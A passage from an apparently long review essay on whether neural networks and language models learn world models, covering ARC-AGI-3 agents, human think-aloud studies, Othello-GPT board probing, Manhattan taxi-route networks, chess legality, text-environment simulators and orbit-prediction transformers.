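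Whether the program itself helps is a separate matter. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Program:** it must also maintain an executable model.
- **Simplification:** it receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
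- **Verification:** on top of this, the program must reproduce every recorded frame exactly, and the agent gets software to check it.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort. The version with verification did best in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used much more resources. Only requiring the model to write a program did not reliably help, since the text version did better with GPT-5.5 at both levels of effort. Switching to a stronger model often helped more than switching methods. With the text version, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

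So a capable model does not need to maintain a program to play these games well. The study doesn't show whether it needs code at all, because the text agents could still write and run short scripts. Rodionov also ran each combination only once, and he claims only that GPT-5.6 Sol has mastered the public games, which were already available when the model came out.

More accurate programs do not always make better players either. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared an agent that could request a simulator with an agent whose simulator was automatically repaired after every failed check. Automatic repair reproduced the games' behaviour much more accurately, yet the agent that used it scored 83.07, while the agent that could request a simulator scored 88.49. Each agent had only one run, so luck could explain the five-point gap. Still, there is good reason to expect a result like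 this, because a simulator may predict every frame correctly without representing the goal, or may be accurate about details that do not affect any decision. In the key game, for example, predicting every change in the wallpaper would make T more accurate but would not help the agent play.

### People thinking aloud

A score doesn't show whether people and models learn a game in the same way. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They kept 144 completed games and collected 250 public runs by language models. Their main comparison uses 119 successful model runs with three elaborate harnesses, including *OPINE-World*.

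| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that described a rule only roughly | 50% | 14% |
| Runs that drew an analogy with something familiar | 26% | 22% |
| Information-seeking actions with no hypothesis | 41% | 11% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong beliefs about rules, later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

The clearest difference between people and the models is in precision. One person described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lure it away, but didn't work out how far behind it was. In the same game, a model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates and noted that it repeated every eight moves. People were also more likely than the models to try unfamiliar things just to see what would happen. This was the purpose of 11% of the models' information-seeking actions, but that figure understates how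 often they did it, because a further 36% mixed several purposes.

People drew analogies in a quarter of their runs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, but dropped the idea when the game did not behave that way. GPT-5.5's confusion with Breakout was therefore less unusual than The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* suggested when it called this a mistake that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make. GPT-5.5 did worse because it spent its moves on such comparisons, not because it made them.

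The models with harnesses also needed fewer moves than people. Where the records allowed a comparison, people recognised a rule on average 91 moves after it first took effect, and models after 24. Once they had recognised all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95 moves to finish it, and models 49. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which told participants that a detailed account mattered more than finishing quickly.

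The comparison also leaves out people who gave up and models that failed, so it can't show what separates success from failure. Another limit is that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked samples and found 97 of 100 judgements about recognised rules correct. The models recorded far more wrong beliefs than people did, but perhaps only because they write down more of what they believe. Both groups corrected a similar share of their wrong beliefs, 73% for people and 76% for models.

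These models learned new rules within a few dozen moves, whereas KataGo still lost to a new kind of ring after practising on about a million positions. The models kept what they had learned in notes, programs and retained reasoning, without changing their weights. In Chollet's terms, they needed little experience of the game but had an enormous, undisclosed amount of earlier experience.

### Small worlds without chance

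The claim that language models cannot form a world model of an unfamiliar environment is no longer tenable, at least for games like these. The strongest evidence is Astra's score on unpublished games, because winning later levels so efficiently requires some grasp of the rules and the goal. These results also count against LeCun's view that a world model needs an entirely new architecture. Opus 4.7, a model from that spring, failed to combine two facts about a paint bucket in one game. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each completed all 25 public games, including that one, with the harness that Lehmann and colleagues built.

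The success does not yet extend to every capable system. In the contest for agents that run offline on a single graphics processor, Banwait's agent, which used an open-weight model, scored 16.53% on hidden games in November. It averaged about 60% in a single pass on the public games. An earlier prize-winner scored 1.21% on hidden games. Banwait's two scores are weighted differently, but a gap this wide is a reason to distrust the near-perfect public scores that many teams report, including about 99.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Banwait's table.

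Winning is also an indirect test of a world model. Opus, for example, won a level with a false theory about teleporting. WorldTest, a method by Archana Warrier and colleagues, tests the world model separately. As Lehmann and colleagues describe it, the learner first explores without any reward and then answers questions that require prediction and planning. In the key game, a player would first wander around and then be asked what happens if someone walks into the door without the key. A player who had only memorised a route to the exit would be unable to answer.

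Liu and colleagues say that AutumnBench, the set of environments that goes with WorldTest, contains hidden states and random outcomes, and they want future tests to draw on both. ARC-AGI-3 already has some hidden state but no randomness. Lehmann and colleagues formalise each of its games as a deterministic machine with fixed rules, a finite grid and a handful of actions. Determinism helps the learner a great deal, because one wrong prediction proves a program wrong, and different outcomes from the same action in the same described state prove that the state description is incomplete. If an action succeeds only 80% of the time, neither inference holds. The learner has to repeat the action to estimate T, and even a perfect estimate will often fail to predict the next frame.

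A biologist whose experiment fails has to decide whether the theory is wrong, an unmeasured condition has changed or the sample was bad. The games don't show whether models that learn fixed rules in a few dozen moves would do as well in a laboratory.

ARC Prize may move towards such problems itself. It planned to release a new version each year, up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), but it does not appear to have announced ARC-AGI-4 yet.

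## Othello boards and Manhattan streets learned from lists of moves

The models that did best at ARC-AGI-3 often left notes and programs that showed researchers which rules the models had found. A network that only predicts the next item in a list leaves no such record, so any world model it has is implicit. Researchers can find an implicit world model most easily when the world is simple enough that they know every state and rule, as with a board game or a street map.

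### Othello without a board

Two players of Othello take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the discs on them.

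In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc (the four centre squares are filled from the start). Its input includes no explicit information that the squares form a grid, that C4 lies next to B4 or that discs have colours. The model started with random weights and was trained only to predict the next move.

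The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. On new games, the random-move version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, they also trained a network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

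### Reading the board and changing it

At each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers. The researchers trained probes to predict from these numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when trained on a network with random weights, so the probe's own training does not by itself explain the low error rate.

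A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the board. Suppose that Black is to move and one row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If that disc were black, there would be nothing to trap, and the move would be illegal unless another line allowed it. Without changing the list of moves that the network had received, the researchers adjusted its internal numbers in small steps until the probe read the white disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers partly restored the original colour.

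They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Those boards cannot have appeared in training, so memorised games don't explain the result. This is much stronger evidence than a high rate of legal moves, because it shows that the predictions depend on the internal board.

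### "Mine" and "yours"

The successful probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the Othello network's internal values, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white, as the earlier probes had assumed. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

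A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The disc's colour is then the product t · m, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe would have to find weights for which

w₁t + w₂m + b

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases of a black disc are t = m = 1 and t = m = −1. Adding the expressions for both gives 2b, so b must be positive. The two cases of a white disc also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No weights can satisfy both, even though the information is all there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researchers may have asked for it in the wrong terms.

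The new code also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one fixed list of numbers to each layer's activity, which left 0.10 errors per position. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors. The internal board is not limited to one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

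### A board made of local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, too few to apply the moves one after another. It has to work out the board afresh from the whole list of moves each time.

In 2024, another group of researchers traced how it does this, and their best guess was that it combines a large number of local rules. One such rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and other rules in later layers then outweigh it. It also covers only those squares, so the network has to learn a separate rule for the same pattern one row down. The group could not rule out that the network also has a single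 compact procedure alongside these rules.

The network doesn't always use its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Cruder clues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as it did earlier, so the network seems to use both the board and some other method.

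Whether this is a world model depends on what the term requires. In the notation of the key game, Othello-GPT has the states S and a map e from the moves so far to the current state. It has no separate transition function T that turns one board into the next, but it can find the result of any move by adding that move to the list and applying e again. If a world model is defined by what a system can predict, Othello-GPT has a very accurate world model of Othello.

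It is much weaker evidence of abstraction. The rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on the board, and someone who has understood it in one row can apply it in every row, or on a 10 by 10 board. If local rules explain everything Othello-GPT does, it never learned what the rows have in common and relied on 20 million games instead. This failure would resemble KataGo's trouble with rings, though nobody seems to have trained an opponent to look for similar failures in Othello-GPT.

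### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. The data did not include the routes, so they generated shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction without giving them a map.

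The networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current junction from the network's activity more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of start and destination pairs that had not appeared in training.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by a network's routes. They gave the network 6,400 pairs of junctions and traced the routes it produced. Their software added a false street only when a route could not continue along a real one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map was full of impossible streets. Some were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

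Such a picture exaggerates the problem, because it gathers every error from thousands of routes on one map. About a fifth of the routes behind it were invalid, partly because the researchers had picked junctions more evenly than taxi passengers do, but maps made from more typical pairs of junctions looked similar. When the researchers inserted random errors into the same share of a set of correct routes, the resulting map was much cleaner. So the network's mistakes are not like the occasional slips of someone with a good map.

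When software had a 1% chance at each turn of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn, always leaving a way to the destination, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and a route of that length has about a 32% chance (1 − 0.99³⁸) of including at least one detour. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all turns were detours.

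### Two tests on four junctions

Legal turns reveal little about a network's map because most wrong maps also permit them. Consider a two-way street with four junctions and nothing beyond either end:

```
west    A ⇄ B ⇄ C ⇄ D    east
```

If we ignore the destination, the state is the driver's current junction. The next turn may be east or west at both B and C, so a network that always permits both turns is correct at either junction without tracking the driver's position. Vafa and colleagues devised two tests, and such a network must fail at least one of them.

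**Sequence compression** checks whether the network allows the same continuations after different routes to the same state. A driver who starts at B ends up back at B after either "east, west" or "west, east", so the same moves are legal after both. If the network permits "east, east" after "west, east" but not after "east, west", it has treated one junction as two and fails the test.

**Sequence distinction** tests whether the network can tell different states apart. From B, "east, east" leads to D. From C, the first step east reaches D and the second is illegal. A network that distinguishes B from C must therefore accept "east, east" from B and reject it from C. The network that permits everything fails this test, although it passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all routes alike.

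Distinction has two scores, recall and precision. Let M be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let M′ be the set of shortest continuations that the network permits after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of M that the network also permits after the first state but not after the second. Precision is the share of M′ that is actually legal from the first state but not from the second. For B and C, with continuations of at most two turns, M contains only "east, east", so recall is 0 if the network permits that from both junctions.

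The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that any two states in the smallest correct description of such a system can be told apart by a sequence of moves that is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

### What the networks scored

Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as permitted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They also applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT:

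| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, which has the famous internal board, passes almost perfectly, but the version trained on championship games fails. The championship version produced a completely legal game every time when left alone, but only 66% of the time when 1% of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, and 5% of the time when 10% were replaced. The figure for the random-game version never fell below 96%. Vafa and others later judged Othello networks less favourably after fine-tuning them on new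 tasks.

One objection to the distinction scores is that a network trained on shortest routes learns what a sensible driver does, and a sensible driver rarely makes a legal turn in the wrong direction. The network may therefore give such a turn a probability below 1% even if it has learned the street correctly. Championship Othello players similarly avoid legal but bad moves. The objection doesn't explain the poor compression scores, because a driver with a given destination should continue the same way from a junction however she got there.

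The compression test is strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and the pair of routes failed if any turn in any continuation fell below the threshold after the other route. When they compared only the next turn, the network trained on random walks scored 100% instead of 50%. The number of samples made little difference to the scores, so the failures seem to be concentrated in particular places, rather than being rare accidents caught by thousands of comparisons. The network trained on shortest routes failed more often at junctions with many two-way streets.

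As Vafa and colleagues point out, random data produced better world models than purposeful data in both cases. But the random datasets were also much larger, with nearly 180 times as many Othello games as the championship dataset and 31 times as many Manhattan routes as the shortest-route dataset. Still, the traffic version of Manhattan had over ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-route version, and a much larger neural network, yet scored no better on compression. The variety of the data therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Random walks reach places that shortest routes avoid, and detours lead drivers to such places.

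A change in the training method has helped only slightly so far. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the shortest routes to train networks to predict up to eight turns ahead, as well as their own later activity. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143 and success with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The network trained on random walks did far better in 2024 with ordinary next-turn prediction.

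### Illegal moves in chess

Commercial language models are trained on writing about chess as well as records of games, but Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argued in mid-2025 that they follow the board less well than Othello-GPT does. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world. Ordinary chess programs have one, because their programmers gave them a data structure that records which piece stands on which square.

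Marcus thinks that language models get through the opening by imitation, since millions of games begin in similar ways. By the middle of the game, the position is almost always new, and the models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried that move in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3 and got it to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. In one game, o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen.

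The queen example is Marcus's best evidence. The model could state the rule, so it must have failed either to apply it or to keep track of where the pieces stood. But an illegal move doesn't show that a model has no representation of the board at all. A language model that plays from a list of moves is like a person playing blindfold, and many amateurs lose track of pieces when they play that way. Marcus's comparison with experienced players, who would never make such a move, is fair only if they can't see the board either.

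Marcus claims more broadly that language models "never induce" proper models of anything. He acknowledges Othello-GPT as the only solid result against him that he has seen, though he still calls it an "alleged" world model. An earlier chess study, which Li and colleagues built on, also counts against his claim. Toshniwal and others trained a language model on records of chess games, and it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board. So this type of network can learn to follow a chess game, but the illegal moves show that general training on text did not reliably teach the models of 2025 to do it.

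The evidence on newer models is thin. In a July blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) judges that language models are "barely at the novice level" in chess. An accompanying paper, *ChessBench* (2026), which names Claude.ai as its author, reports that Claude Opus made a legal move only 8% of the time, or 73% when given a list of all legal moves. The paper presents this as proof that the model lacks an adequate internal board.

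The 73% is odder than the 8%, because a model given the list of legal moves can pick any of them and be right, without any idea of the position. The other 27% of answers must therefore have failed for another reason, such as being in the wrong format, and the same problem may have lowered the 8%. The large gain from the list still suggests that the model struggles to find legal moves, which supports Marcus on chess. The 2026 models that succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 could keep notes about the state or write a program to track it, which makes the task much easier, so their success conflicts less with this result than it might seem to.

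### Language models that simulate an environment

Marcus's argument also implies that language models should make poor simulators, because a simulator has to keep track of the state over many steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in text environments. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent carries out household tasks by writing commands, such as to open a drawer, and the environment returns a description of what happens. They trained a language model to write the environment's responses, which in effect requires it to learn T.

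Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions from each of three environments, with GPT-4o as the agent. It predicted the environment's next answer word for word 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples but no fine-tuning, scored 77% and 73%. Exact matching penalises a correct answer in different words, so these figures may understate how accurate the general models were.

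Single-step results can mislead, as they did with Manhattan, so the researchers also tested whole sessions. An agent worked on a task entirely inside the simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. If the simulator had tracked an object incorrectly, the actions should have failed there. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.91 in SciWorld. Six of the seven had supplied no training data, so the simulator also worked for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o.

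The SciWorld result is better than single-step accuracy would suggest. If 98.6% of steps are right and errors are independent, a 30-step session is entirely right only about 65% of the time, so many errors must have been in details that did not affect the task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a huge variety of search results, the ratio was only 0.67.

These results suggest the opposite of the Manhattan study, but the tasks differ. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator receives a full description of the starting state, including the layout, so it can read where things are and only has to learn how actions change them. This should help it in a household it has not seen before. The Manhattan networks had to store all 9,846 streets in their weights. As in the Manhattan study, Li, Wang and their colleagues conclude that a reliable simulator needs examples of widely varied behaviour,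 and they kept failed sessions in the training data for that reason.

Developers have since extended the method to real software. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how seven kinds of environment respond, including a command line, a web browser and an Android phone. In one example, the model has to predict that a program will run out of memory and write the resulting error message. The team reports that, on its own benchmark, its models simulate these environments better than leading general models do. It also reports that agents which practised in simulations improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

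A language model can also write a world model as a program, as some ARC-AGI-3 players did. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five models to do this for nine simple games described in words. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a complete and consistent program or table, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' reference version. The most common error was adding states or actions that were not in the reference.

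The models may have understood the games despite the low number. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts, whereas Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, did so nine times. Opus 5 is far more capable in most other respects, so higher scores may partly reflect plainer descriptions. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. The comparison also lowers a model's score for splitting one state into two, even if the split doesn't affect play. The Manhattan tests avoid this problem because they check only which continuations a model permits, so two states that permit the same continuations count as one, however the program describes them.

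## Planetary orbits predicted without Newton's law

The Othello and Manhattan networks had practised only one kind of question, which move or turn comes next. A world model should also help with new questions about the same world. Astronomy offers a famous example of the difference. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and he could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also covers cannonballs and tides:

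F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to new tasks. Keyon Vafa, who led the study, also led the earlier work on Manhattan taxi routes.

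### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions either every week or every six months, which gave 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. An interval covers about two million kilometres, roughly 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the sun.

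They then trained a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, to predict the next token. Each step in a transformer can draw directly on all earlier ones. The model had 109 million weights, about as many as a small language model from 2019.

On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. In a harder test, the network saw the first 50 steps of 200 new sequences and had to continue them from its own predictions. The table compares its mean squared error with that of two crude methods:

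| Steps ahead | 1 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the orbit's average position | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Always repeat the previous position | 0.00012 | 0.00014 | 0.040 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000000016 | 0.000037 |

The transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the better crude method at one step and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

### Five laws of gravitation

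Next, the researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. They began with the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force for 1% of the observations. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The scaled force is then (r_min / r)², where r is the planet's distance from the sun and r_min is the smallest value of r. A planet at 1.2 times its smallest distance should feel a scaled force of 1/1.44, or about 0.69. The network needed only the direction of the sun and the relative distance, but its predictions were still poor.

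In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Implied law: F is proportional to |
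|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

No two formulas agree, and three of them leave out distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that guesses each force from the two most similar known cases. The same software recovered Newton's law from those guesses in all five samples, so neither the task nor the software made the law impossible to find.

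The safer conclusion is that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. The formulas don't show that the network had stored five laws, because symbolic regression has to return a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and the formula then depends on which data happened to be sampled.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only positions can't work it out. The researchers largely addressed this problem. In the larger experiment, the training data included two true forces from every test orbit, which are enough to determine the product of the masses, leaving only distance to account for. They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. That network implied the law F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), in which force correctly weakens with distance, but the law has the wrong form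 and omits one of the masses.

### Three general language models

The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they could not fine-tune. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of the paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), gives the force laws implied by the predictions as F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

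These formulas are weak evidence about what the models understood. In the paper's example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun shrinks only from 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's, so the force grows by about 11%. Forces differ more than tenfold between the five systems. A formula containing only a mass can therefore fit most of the variation, even if the model took distance into account. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones have since faced harder tests of the same kind.

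### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one property of an orbit, so Vafa and his colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it examines how the network learns. The network is given a few examples, and its predictions about other cases reveal its inductive bias. A network with the right world model should favour rules that depend only on the state.

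When the number of states is finite, the researchers invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, then record its outputs for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Let s(x) be the true state that input x leads to, and let f_D be the network after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = E[ 1(f_D(x) = f_D(x′)) | s(x) = s(x′) ]

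D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(f_D(x) = f_D(x′)) | s(x) ≠ s(x′) ],

where 1(…) is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, meaning that it gives the same output to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states.

An illustration that Vafa gave in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) makes a convenient example. A frog sits in a row of lily pads and calls out each of its moves: "left", "right" or "stay". A listener has to work out where it is. Suppose that there are two pads and the frog starts on pad 1. Suppose also that the network uses a shortcut and treats every sequence containing "right" as ending on pad 2. The last four columns show its outputs in four tasks, headed by the true labels of pads 1 and 2:

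| Calls | True pad | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs share a pad, giving eight comparisons over the four tasks. The outputs are equal in six, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. The other four pairs are on different pads, giving 16 comparisons. The outputs are equal in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

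A network that tracked the frog perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels are the same for both pads half the time. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, 2 · R-IB − 1 and 2 · D-IB give that scale, and the shortcut gets 0.5 on both. Neither score is enough alone, as with the two Manhattan tests.

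Because orbits have infinitely many states, the researchers used labels that vary smoothly with the planet's position, velocity and mass. They compared the network with a simple learner that was given the true state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and his colleagues applied the probe to five kinds of network trained on the frog's calls or on Othello games. After training, the networks' top predictions were always legal with five pads, and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores were much lower. The table includes a transformer with random weights for comparison, along with two designs that keep a running summary of the sequence, the older LSTM and the newer Mamba-2:

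| | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads grew, and the transformer did worst. In Othello, training made the transformer no better at respecting states and worse at distinguishing them.

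The researchers suspected that the networks group states by their legal next moves. For example, the three middle pads in a row of five permit the same calls, and two different Othello boards can permit the same moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. This grouping can't be the full explanation, though, because the score for boards with different legal moves was also far from perfect.

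These results are compatible with the success of linear probes on Othello-GPT, because a network can represent the board internally and still not use that representation when it learns a new task from a hundred examples.

The random labels also make the test harsher than it looks. A person who knew the board perfectly would expect two boards that differ by one disc to have the same label, but the D-IB score counts that guess as a failure. The networks did better on more natural tasks. When fine-tuned to report which colour has more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so learning to predict moves must have given it useful information about the discs. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97 and come from only a few networks.

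### 7,000 unrelated tokens

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how the researchers had set it up. They looked first at the tokens, which stand for strips of space. Tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stand for neighbouring strips, but the network starts with an unrelated list of 768 random numbers for each and has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. When they used a linear probe to read the true coordinates from the lists that the original network had learned, R² was only about 0.86. In this internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Liu and his colleagues argued that a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance.

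To find out what makes a good map, they trained small transformers on a simpler movement, a point swinging back and forth. They varied the number of different tokens for its position, V, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. The error of the map closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V between 64 and 1,024 and D between 6,400 and 102,400. Take the smallest amount of data, 6,400 tokens. With V = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.014, so R² is about 0.99. With V = 1,024, the error is 0.22 and R² falls to 0.78. Making the strips eight times finer thus multiplies the error by 16, and it takes about 11 times as much data, or 71,000 tokens, to make up for it.

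The formula does not explain why the original network's map was poor. It would predict an almost perfect map for 7,000 tokens per coordinate and 20 billion tokens of data, though these values are far outside the range used to fit it. Liu and his colleagues found that improvement slowed markedly in larger runs, but those runs stopped at 100 million tokens.

It is also doubtful that the network lacked accurate distances, since it could hardly have predicted positions so well if no layer could recover where the planet was. The researchers acknowledge that the map might exist in a form that a linear probe misses. Linear probes missed the colours of Othello discs in this way until someone tested for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The tokens probably made learning harder, but repairing the map did not produce Newton's law either.

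### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

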